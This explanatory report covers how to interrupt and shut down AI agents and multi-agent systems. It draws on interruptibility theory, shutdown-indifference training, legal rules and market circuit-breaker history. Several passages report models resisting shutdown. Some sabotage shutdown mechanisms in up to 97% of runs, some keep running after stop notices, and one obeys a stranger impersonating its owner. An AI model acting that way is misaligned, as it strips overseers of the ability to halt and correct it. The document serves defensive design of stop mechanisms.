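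A developer could instead give each interrupted run the reward the agent would have expected, which is roughly how Yudkowsky describes Orseau and Armstrong's approach. This yields 0.80 if staff interrupt at random and 0.94 if they pick out the bad purchases, but it also rewards the agent for attempting bad purchases. The company would probably do best to record why staff intervened, penalise the purchases that were actually bad, and apply a neutral correction only to the other interrupted runs.

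Time limits are interruptions too, and they can change how a model behaves within a single run even when its weights are frozen. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested five model families on four tasks, cutting models short or changing the task while they were still reasoning. Models that did well undisturbed sometimes failed under these conditions, and the recurring failures included what the paper calls panic and self-doubt. Biyani and colleagues describe a model that was ordered to stop because its budget was nearly spent and took the order as a reason to finish faster.

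The multi-agent problem comes closest to its original form when agents learn from their context. If an agent saves a note that staff stopped it after it asked for approval, it may ask less often in future, even though its model hasn't changed. If the note goes into shared memory, agents that nobody has interrupted can pick up the same habit, much as Bob's car learned from Adam's braking.

Deleting all such notes would be equivalent to discarding interrupted steps, but here it could do harm. If staff stop a booking agent after it has bought the flight but before it has booked the hotel, the next agent needs a record of this, or it may buy a second flight. Orseau and Armstrong described a related difficulty with scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. An agent should prepare for those, so it can't act as though they will never happen, and they suggest this may need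 a completely different solution.

A company could keep the state of the work in shared memory but leave out who interrupted whom. To check whether this is enough, it could test a rough version of El Mhamdi and colleagues' second condition. It would give copies of an agent the same requests and notes, except that the notes for half the copies would also mention the interruption, and compare how often the two groups ask for approval.

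### Agents that don't mind when a run ends

The most developed theory since 2024 is about training agents to have no preference about when someone stops them. Thorstad sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's argument for this approach. Suppose an agent can press its own shutdown button, prevent others from pressing it, or leave it alone. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, the agent will prevent others from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects from continuing to run, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of the consequences, and Thorstad notes that some natural replies to the argument reject this assumption.

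The result would not apply to an agent with no preference either way. Thornley's *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* proposes training agents to pursue their goals well for any given length of run and to choose randomly between lengths. The reward for a run shrinks if the agent has often chosen that length before. For example, if each repeat cut the reward by 10%, a long run worth 10 points the first time would be worth 9 the second time and 8.1 the third, so always choosing the long run would stop being worthwhile. Simple agents trained this way in grid worlds learned to do both.

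Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger reinforcement-learning agents and to language models. Their own summary describes a test, unlike the training tasks, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training lowered the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These are large reductions, but 0.30 is still high for a system of many agents. If ten agents each had a 0.30 probability of interfering and decided independently, the probability that at least one would interfere is about 97%.

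Thorstad objects that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make agents perform worse. Cullen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agents, however, scored 11% to 18% higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward. The two claims don't directly contradict each other, because usefulness here means how well an agent does for each length of run, which may not include what a user loses when an agent that is indifferent to length ends a job early.

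The proposal concerns one agent's preferences about how long it runs. An orchestrator trained this way might accept its own shutdown but still learn, from notes or later training, to give less work to the sub-agents that staff interrupt most often. If those are the sub-agents that ask for approval, work will shift towards the ones that don't.

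## Stopping a running system of many agents

Even an agent that accepts shutdown keeps working until a stop order reaches it. In a system of many agents, the person trying to stop it may not know how many are running, which of them have stopped, or what the others have already sent.

An interruption has five stages. A person or a monitoring program has to detect the problem. Someone with the authority to stop the system has to decide to do so. The order has to reach every agent. The work has to end up in a safe state, so that, for example, the company hasn't paid for a flight without naming a traveller. Finally, if the company wants to restart the system, someone has to resume the work without repeating or losing any of it.

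Delays add up across these stages. Suppose a monitor needs 30 seconds to raise an alarm, the employee on duty needs four minutes to read it and decide, and the stop order takes five seconds to spread. An agent that makes ten requests a second will make 2,750 of them in that time. The employee's four minutes are 87% of the total, so delivering the order faster would hardly help.

Sometimes a warning comes too late for a person to act on it. *The Law of Stop* cites a study of agents that drift towards breaking a rule one small step at a time. A monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If each step takes ten seconds, that leaves 37 seconds, and an employee might need that long just to open the log. A company with such a monitor should let software respond first and have a person review the response afterwards.

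### Pausing, ending, revoking and rolling back

People use "stopping" for at least four different actions.

| Action | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent takes no new steps but keeps its context and tasks | Requests already sent; offers that may expire |
| End | The agent's program closes, and any context nobody saved disappears | Requests already sent; sub-agents; half-finished work |
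| Revoke permissions | Services refuse the agent's requests | A running agent, which may try another route |
| Roll back | Staff or software restore files and cancel transactions | Whatever nobody can take back, such as an email someone has read |

Suppose staff notice that the booking agent's sub-agents are buying tickets from the wrong airport. They should first revoke the permission to pay, then pause the agents and save their contexts, and only then cancel the tickets and decide which agents to end. Ending the agents at once would destroy the contexts that show why they bought the wrong tickets, and if staff cancelled the tickets first, the agents could buy them again. But if an agent is deleting files and nobody can quickly revoke its access, staff should end it and accept the loss of its context.

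A service can also refuse requests from agents it doesn't control. As *The Law of Stop* recounts, Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 attack on its systems without knowing where it came from.

### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

Like other limits on agents, a stop can be a request that works only if the agent obeys it, or software outside the model can enforce it. Munirathinam measured both kinds of stop in single agents in June 2026.

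In the test of requests, agents running GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk, memory and workload, which took several commands. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to stop, run nothing further and report back. No agent stopped in any of the 40 runs. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. When the notice came at the end of the server's output, none of the 20 final reports mentioned it. When it came more visibly, as a message in the conversation, all 20 reports mentioned it, but the agents had still finished the check.

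With the notice in the server's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Even an 80% stopping rate is poor for a group, since ten such agents deciding independently would all stop only about 11% of the time.

Munirathinam also tested showing agents a notice barring automated access before they began their task, and four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. Munirathinam concludes that requests work better at the start than midway. GPT-4o-mini's results fit that conclusion, since it withdrew every time at the start and never stopped midway, but Gemini withdrew in only 11 of 20 runs at the start. The tasks also differed, so it is safer to conclude that a company should test the model it uses at both points.

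The enforced stop used a program that scanned every tool result for the notice and ended the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared. It worked in all 120 runs across six models, whereas agents that were only asked to stop on the same task did so in 28 of 120. As Munirathinam points out, the perfect score follows from the design. It shows that the program worked with six models but does not measure how those models behave. The program stopped none of the 60 runs without a notice, but by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. Most of the models were old by late 2026 and the tasks were harmless, so the 23% compliance rate may not hold for current systems.

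Stronger wording doesn't reliably keep models from resisting shutdown. *The Law of Stop* reports on more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when their instructions told them to allow shutdown. Moving that instruction to the system prompt, which is supposed to carry more weight than a user's message, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%.

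Agents can also obey a stop order from the wrong person. In a case from the *Agents of Chaos* trial, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Similarly, if agents stop when they read a particular line of text, anyone who can put that line on a web page can stop every agent that reads it. The company should therefore sign its stop orders, as it signs the tokens that give agents authority.

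### Sending the order down a tree

An orchestrator may be the only agent the operator knows about. In a *recursive shutdown*, the orchestrator passes the stop order to its sub-agents, which pass it to theirs, and so on. An *orphaned agent* is a sub-agent that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped.

Suppose an orchestrator starts five agents, each of those starts five more, and this continues for four levels. The system then has

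$$1+5+25+125+625=781$$

agents. Suppose each link passes the order on with probability 0.99, and a missed link cuts off everything below it. An agent on level $k$ stops only if all $k$ links above it work, which has probability $0.99^k$. The expected number of agents that keep running is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}5^k\,(1-0.99^k)\approx 0.05+0.50+3.71+24.63\approx 28.9.$$

About 29 agents, or nearly 4% of the system, keep running after the shutdown even though 99% of links work. Most of them are on the lowest level, where agents probably do the actual buying and writing. The probability that every agent stops is about 0.04%.

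The number of agents left running varies widely around the average. A broken link at the bottom leaves one agent running, while a break in one of the five links just below the orchestrator leaves 156. At least one of those five links fails in about 5% of shutdowns.

Sending the stop order twice over each link would cut the expected number of agents still running to about 0.3 if the two attempts failed independently, but often they won't. If a sub-agent's machine has frozen, for example, the second message will fail for the same reason as the first. Requiring confirmation helps more. Each agent stops giving out work as soon as the order arrives, waits until its sub-agents report that everything beneath them has stopped, and only then shuts down. The operator can then see which branches haven't reported. An orchestrator that shuts down first can't collect these reports, and the operator may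 take its silence to mean that the whole system has stopped.

Another approach is to list every agent in a record kept outside the tree. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market where agents trade with one another inside a controlled environment. Authorised overseers could stop a single action or an agent's whole run, and the system would track every process that an agent had started or delegated to others. In the example, an operator with such a list could send the stop order directly to each of the 780 sub-agents. If 1% of those messages failed, about eight agents would keep running instead of 29, and the operator would know which ones to check.

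This proposal is untested, and it depends on a complete list of agents. The software that starts agents would have to record each one before starting it. Tomašev and colleagues would also require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a registered identity linked to an owner. A company can enforce this on its own machines, but not when a sub-agent hires an outside service that runs unregistered agents of its own.

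### Expiry times and population caps

An expiry time on permissions limits how long an agent can act if a stop order doesn't reach it. Suppose every permission lasts ten minutes and only a central server can renew it. Once the operator tells the server to stop renewing permissions, all 29 agents still running lose theirs within ten minutes, wherever they are in the tree.

The limit is weaker if agents renew their own sub-agents' permissions. Suppose the order fails to reach an agent just below the orchestrator. That agent's permission lasts up to ten more minutes. Just before it runs out, the agent can give its sub-agents another ten. They can do the same for theirs, so agents on the lowest level could keep running for 40 minutes. The company can restore the ten-minute limit with a rule that no permission may outlast the one it came from.

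With a ten-minute expiry, 29 agents each making ten requests a second could still make 174,000 requests before their permissions ran out. A 30-second expiry would cut that to 8,700, but the server would have to handle about 26 renewals a second. If the server failed for longer than 30 seconds, the whole system would stop, perhaps in the middle of a payment. A company could use short expiry times for payments and deletions and longer ones for reading web pages. It should also set the surrounding software to end any agent that can't renew its permission. Otherwise the agent could keep running up computing costs and using anything that doesn't check permissions.

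Orphaned agents can also multiply. If each of the 29 started a new agent every two minutes, and the new ones did the same, there would be 928 after ten minutes, more than in the original system. A population cap would normally prevent such growth, but a fixed cap of 781 would allow most of it, because the shutdown would have freed about 750 places. The operator should therefore set the cap to zero before sending the stop order, so that no agent can start another while the order spreads.

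### Work that is still in transit

Stopping every agent doesn't cancel the requests they have already sent. Suppose a sub-agent sends an airline a payment of \$640 and the stop takes effect one second later, before any reply arrives. The request may have got lost, or the airline may have refused it or taken the money. The sub-agent's records look the same in all three cases, so staff risk buying a second ticket if they repeat the payment and leaving the traveller without one if they don't.

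The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference number. If the airline receives the same number twice, it treats the second request as a repeat and sends back the original result. This works only if the airline supports it. Otherwise, someone has to ask the airline what happened before the work can resume.

Messages between the company's own agents cause similar trouble. Suppose the flight agent transfers \$1,200 of its budget to the hotel agent. It subtracts the amount and sends a message, but the system stops before the message arrives, so the saved records show \$1,200 less than the company had. If the software saved the flight agent's records just before the transfer and the hotel agent's just after, the same \$1,200 would appear twice. Setting every agent to stop at 14:20 wouldn't solve this, because computers' clocks differ slightly and some messages would still be in transit.

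Engineers can get a consistent record with markers. When the stop order or another agent's marker arrives, whichever comes first, the software around each agent saves the agent's state and sends a marker to every agent it communicates with, after its last ordinary message. It then logs messages from each of the other agents until that agent's marker arrives. Together, the saved states and logged messages account for the \$1,200 exactly once, provided that messages arrive in the order they were sent. But airlines and hotels won't send markers, so the company still has to compare its records with theirs.

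An immediate halt can be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* compares it to cutting the power at a chemical plant, which can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore follow a set sequence. An agent halfway through moving customer records between databases may similarly need to finish the current batch. The notice in Munirathinam's proposed standard lets an agent complete only the smallest step needed to reach a safe state. Builders should define that step in advance and set a time limit for it, because an agent that judges for itself what is necessary could use the exception to finish its whole task.

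### Resuming under new instructions

Tomašev and colleagues want the system to be able to resume safely if an investigation finds that a stop was unwarranted. An operator could first compare the saved records with the outside world, where fares may have changed and hotels may have released their rooms. The operator would then issue new permissions and restart the agents a few at a time.

Staff often stop a system to change what it does next. Two studies of "interruptible" models mainly measure how well models take in such a change, so they are more useful for judging how a system resumes than whether it stops.

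*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on imitation websites, including a shop and a forum. An agent received an incomplete or mistaken request, and 60% of the way through its expected run the user added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. The user never told the agent to stop. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models tested, completing 91 tasks (55%), while the others completed between 23% and 44%. Success mostly levelled off after about ten further actions, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't.

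These figures don't measure how much harm the interruption did, because the comparison runs never received the added requirement. Opus satisfied the final request in only 22 of them. Measuring the harm would require comparing the interrupted runs with runs in which the agent had the full request from the beginning.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, first released in October 2025, tested models on maths and programming problems rather than on agent tasks. In the test most similar to stopping an agent, it cut off a model's reasoning and required an immediate answer. When cut off early on hard problems, some models kept reasoning inside their answers, which became up to ten times longer than usual. Ordering a model to finish thinking therefore doesn't guarantee that it will finish sooner, but using software to halt its text generation does.

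In another part, asking the model to hurry reduced accuracy by up to 30% on hard problems. The remaining part changed the problem while the model was working on it. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late, often because the model doubted the change and continued with the original version. Adding a sentence confirming that the user had sent the change removed the loss on two easier sets of maths problems. This remedy would be risky in an agent, since a hostile web page could contain the same sentence. Software outside the model should verify who sent a change before passing it on.

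### Who may stop the system

A company can have a reliable stop mechanism that nobody feels entitled to use. *The Law of Stop* argues that the rules for a stop must settle who may order it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, for example, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. A company could let any employee pause its booking agents, let the engineer on duty shut them down, and require a second person to review the evidence before the agents restart.

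The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider has to build this capability. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system has to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The duty in Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the system. An agent that only books travel would probably not count as high-risk.

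*The Law of Stop* criticises the Act for not specifying who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. No public authority can use the built-in stop. The Act also assumes there is one system to halt. An operator could intervene at the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips or the power supply. Different firms may control each of these. Closing the agent's program leaves the model available to everyone else, and stopping the model doesn't cancel instructions it has already issued. Cutting the power may destroy the logs.

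Other countries' rules have gaps too. *The Law of Stop* examined 40 laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to a system in operation. Vietnam's law divides the duties most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system, and public agencies can require a suspension when necessary.

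Clearer authority alone won't be enough for agents. *The Law of Stop* also analysed 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. That proportion depends heavily on a decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as legal problems. For agentic systems, which made up about a tenth of the incidents, the technical ability to stop them was usually missing.

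### False alarms and reluctance

Stopping a system does more damage when more people rely on it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until 1 July. A company that can't pause its flight agents without also pausing its payroll agents has the same problem on a smaller scale. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

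When real emergencies are rare, most alarms will be false even if the monitor is good. If one hour in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous hours but also raises an alarm in 1% of harmless ones, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real one.

Acting on such an alarm can still make sense if the first response is cheap. Suppose a real problem would cost \$20,000, and either pausing or ending the agents would prevent it. A pause that costs \$100 is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem exceeds 0.5%, so the company should pause on every alarm. Ending the agents and redoing their work might cost \$5,000, which would be worthwhile only if the probability exceeded 25%. The software could therefore pause the agents automatically and leave the decision to end them to someone who has looked at the evidence.

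Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar graduated response, using circuit breakers like those that halt trading in financial markets. When a measure such as the number of transactions rises too fast, the system first makes actions more expensive or limits how often certain agents can act. In the most serious cases, it pauses all non-essential activity until someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The operator would have to decide beforehand which activity is essential, because agents competing for resources could all call their work essential.

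People also fail to stop systems when they should. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, and training doesn't always overcome reluctance. *The Law of Stop* cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, even though the rules require it.

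An employee may hesitate to stop 781 agents because everyone will see the lost work but not any harm the stop prevented. Managers can reduce this pressure by promising not to punish reasonable stops that turn out to be unnecessary. They can also hold unannounced drills with harmless tasks, timing how long the employee takes to act and counting the agents that keep running. If 99% of the links to the agents work, engineers should find about eight broken ones to repair after a drill with 781 agents. The company should keep records of the drills out of its training data so that later models don't learn from them how to avoid being stopped.

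## The record of automated markets and aircraft collision avoidance

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, and airliners carry computers that direct them away from each other when other safeguards have failed. Both kinds of system have failed publicly, and investigators have reconstructed some of the failures second by second. This is the most detailed record of stopping fast automated systems and tracing their failures, although trading programs and collision-avoidance computers can do far less than a language-model agent.

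### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points down on the day. Almost five months later, staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

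Volume was a poor measure of demand that day. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program counted all of this as volume and sold faster. If each contract it sold changed hands 12 times in the next minute, each sale would lead to 1.08 further sales (9% of 12), and selling would keep growing. If each changed hands only ten times, the figure would be 0.9 and the effect would die out. As with the two Amazon sellers, the danger came from the combination of two rules.

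At 2:45:28 CME's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011) explains that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices had widened considerably, and that the pause is meant to keep a falling price from triggering stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops far enough. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised, according to the official report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Staff slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented that May also show the rebound starting from the pause.

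In its reply to the report, which the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces, CME credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME was praising its own mechanism, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause. But the price had been falling for several minutes and turned within seconds of the pause, so the pause probably helped.

The pause stopped the fall only in the E-mini. Shares trade on other exchanges, which did not pause, and many kept falling after 2:45 because buyers had withdrawn. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. A trader who had bought at a very low price and already resold the shares could have the purchase cancelled but still be bound by the sale. In its reply, CME asked regulators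 to require similar pauses, and uniform price limits, across all the connected markets.

### Who caused the crash

Even with good official records, responsibility is hard to divide. By 2:45 the investor's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same period, all "fundamental" sellers, those reducing their holdings rather than trading in and out, sold more than 80,000 net, including the program's sales, while fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. That was enough to cover either the program's sales or the other sellers' roughly 45,000, but not both. Removing either group of sales would have left enough buyers, so each looks decisive. This reasoning assumes that everyone else would have traded as before.

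The program also sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. The same rule ran during both the crash and the recovery, which suggests the state of the market mattered at least as much as the order.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined the E-mini's transaction records for the day of the crash and the three days before. In the 2014 version, they conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. In the abstract of the version published in 2017, they make the narrower claim that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. If so, monitoring each trader for unusual behaviour would have revealed little wrong with the high-frequency traders.

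Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. They argue that traders who normally keep the E-mini's price in line with that of a matching share fund stopped doing so shortly before the worst of the fall, so buyers in one market no longer supported prices in the other.

In October 2010 *The New York Times*, as quoted in *Mother Jones*, called it significant that the report had found no market manipulation. In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini on several days, including 6 May 2010. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his program kept up to \$200 million of sell orders in the market, at times more than a fifth of all sell orders, and moved them repeatedly to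 avoid selling. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

His plea established that he had broken the law, but not that he had caused the crash. He had switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the official explanation was consistent with the data. In their simulations, a large sell order in fragile market conditions could produce such a crash without any spoofing.

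Investigators took almost five years to link one set of orders to a person, and the cause was still disputed afterwards. The choice of records also mattered, because even an exact list of completed trades contains almost no trace of a spoofer, who misleads other traders with orders that never become trades.

### A record of every order

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a complete record of orders in US shares and options. At the time, regulators had several audit trails. To follow an order across brokers and exchanges, they had to merge files with different formats and identifiers, which was slow and caused errors. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives the history of the replacement, the consolidated audit trail (CAT). The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the system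 fully implemented in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

Brokers and exchanges report each order when they receive it, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out. Each participant gives the order its own identifier, and the central system links these identifiers under a single number. An investigator can then follow an order through several firms, even if its owner cancelled it a fraction of a second later. Investigators would want something close to this for a task that passes through several companies' agents.

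The CAT has cost far more than expected. The SEC estimated annual running costs of \$55.8 million in 2016, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded \$248 million. Volume explains much of the difference. The system was planned for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but it received 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. At the 2024 volume, the 2025 budget comes to about \$1.60 per million records, compared with \$3.80 in the original estimate.

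Regulators have since cut the budget to about \$156 million for 2026, partly by storing less data. An amendment that the SEC (2026) approved in March lets the operators delete all data older than three years and stop producing interim versions of the linked order histories unless a regulator asks for one. The SEC put the savings at \$50 million to \$70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Investigations can take longer than three years, and a similar rule for futures data would have allowed the records of 6 May 2010 to be deleted well before authorities charged Sarao.

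For privacy reasons, the CAT also no longer holds customers' names and addresses. It can still group one customer's trades across brokers under an anonymous identifier, but regulators have to ask the brokers who the customer is. This makes the database less attractive to thieves but adds a step to investigations. An agent identifier involves the same trade-off if its owner is named only in the company's own files.

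In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and paying for it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* attributes the change to the difficulty of running a database with 29 owners. Brokers would report largely the same information as now, but some rules on synchronising clocks would apply to the exchanges for the first time.

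Even the complete system would have missed the central evidence about the Flash Crash, because it covers shares and share options but not futures. Neither the investor's E-mini contracts nor Sarao's orders would have appeared in it. The share and futures markets are tightly connected, but different regulators oversee them, and the system covers only one regulator's markets.

### Knight Capital and the missing off switch

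On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than \$460 million because it couldn't stop its own software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used a router, a program that divides customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July it installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server.

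Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old function. When flagged orders arrived that morning, the eighth server kept sending out new orders without end. From 212 customer orders, it produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Retesting Power Peg by itself could have exposed the fault, so this was an ordinary software defect rather than emergent behaviour, but the incident is still useful here as evidence about stopping automated systems.

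Knight had warnings from 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

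The account had a limit of \$2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of \$3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and \$3.15 billion in stocks it had sold. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed \$2 million in less than a second. No employee could have reacted that quickly, but an automatic block on new orders could have limited the loss to a tiny fraction of its final size.

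Staff tried to repair the router while it was trading instead of disconnecting it. They made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which left Power Peg to handle the flagged orders there too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight lost an average of about \$10 million for each minute they spent looking for the cause. At that rate, a rule to disconnect first and diagnose later would have been worth following even if most alarms were false.

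Knight's orders also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight paid a \$12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. The rule had been adopted almost two years before the incident, and Knight had reviewed its own compliance and concluded that it met the rule.

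Knight had already lost nearly \$7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after the market opened. The firm changed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### What later halts achieved

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced a rule called limit up-limit down, which forbids trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

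The rule had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after falls in China. By the SEC staff's count, it paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The bands prevented trades at one cent, but they disrupted exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With some shares paused or not yet open, traders couldn't be sure what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss, so many withdrew. Some funds then fell much further than the shares they held, which set off more pauses. The exchanges later changed the way paused securities reopen.

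A second kind of halt stops the whole US share market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading ends for the day. The 7% threshold triggered halts four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Halt began (New York time) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
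| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than the level that had triggered the halt. This doesn't show that the halts failed, since investors had good reasons to sell in March 2020 and a pause couldn't remove them. A working group from the exchanges and the industry concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, but the index never reached the 13% threshold, which is consistent with that conclusion. On 16 March the halt came about a second after the opening, when many shares had not yet traded, so it also interrupted the setting of the day's first prices.

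China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market until the next day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, and the market closed about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index had fallen 7% within about two minutes of reopening after the halt, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said that the breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had not worked as intended, and it blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors trade early as the index nears a threshold and so speed its fall.

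### Whether a halt attracts the price

In the magnet effect, traders who expect a halt hurry to act before it, and so make it more likely. Subrahmanyam gave the idea a formal model in 1994. A simplified version compares two costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a halt will trap a seller, $L$ the cost of being trapped, and $c$ the cost of selling at once at a poor price. Selling early is worthwhile if

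$$pL > c.$$

If selling at once costs a trader 0.5% and being locked in until the next day costs 3%, the trader should sell early whenever the probability of a closure exceeds one in six. Each early sale lowers the price and raises that probability for everyone else. If a halt lasts only 15 minutes and being trapped costs 0.4%, selling early always loses more than waiting, even when the halt is certain.

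The inequality helps explain why China's breaker worked so badly. After the first halt, the index had to fall only two more percentage points for the market to close for the day, compared with 13 in the United States. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar result with a full market model, in which volatility rises as the price nears the threshold and the breaker makes reaching it more likely.

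Evidence for the magnet effect, in which prices accelerate towards a trading limit, is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could not trade beyond a daily limit. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but had only weak evidence of the same effect at the lower one. Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into an auction of about five minutes. This fits the inequality, because a Spanish seller who missed the limit could still sell a few minutes later.

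Researchers can't easily isolate the effect, because a price that approaches a limit is usually moving fast already, and they need to know how it would have moved without the limit. China's two closures are especially weak evidence because the yuan was falling and investors expected large shareholders to sell when a six-month ban on such sales expired on 8 January. Chinese shares kept falling after regulators suspended the breaker, and lost about a fifth of their value that month. The breaker may well have sped up the two collapses, but it did not cause the whole decline.

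A company that pauses its agents could give them the same incentive to rush, like the language model that hurried to finish when its budget ran low. An agent has less to gain by rushing if the pause is short and preserves its unfinished work than if a shutdown discards that work.

### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

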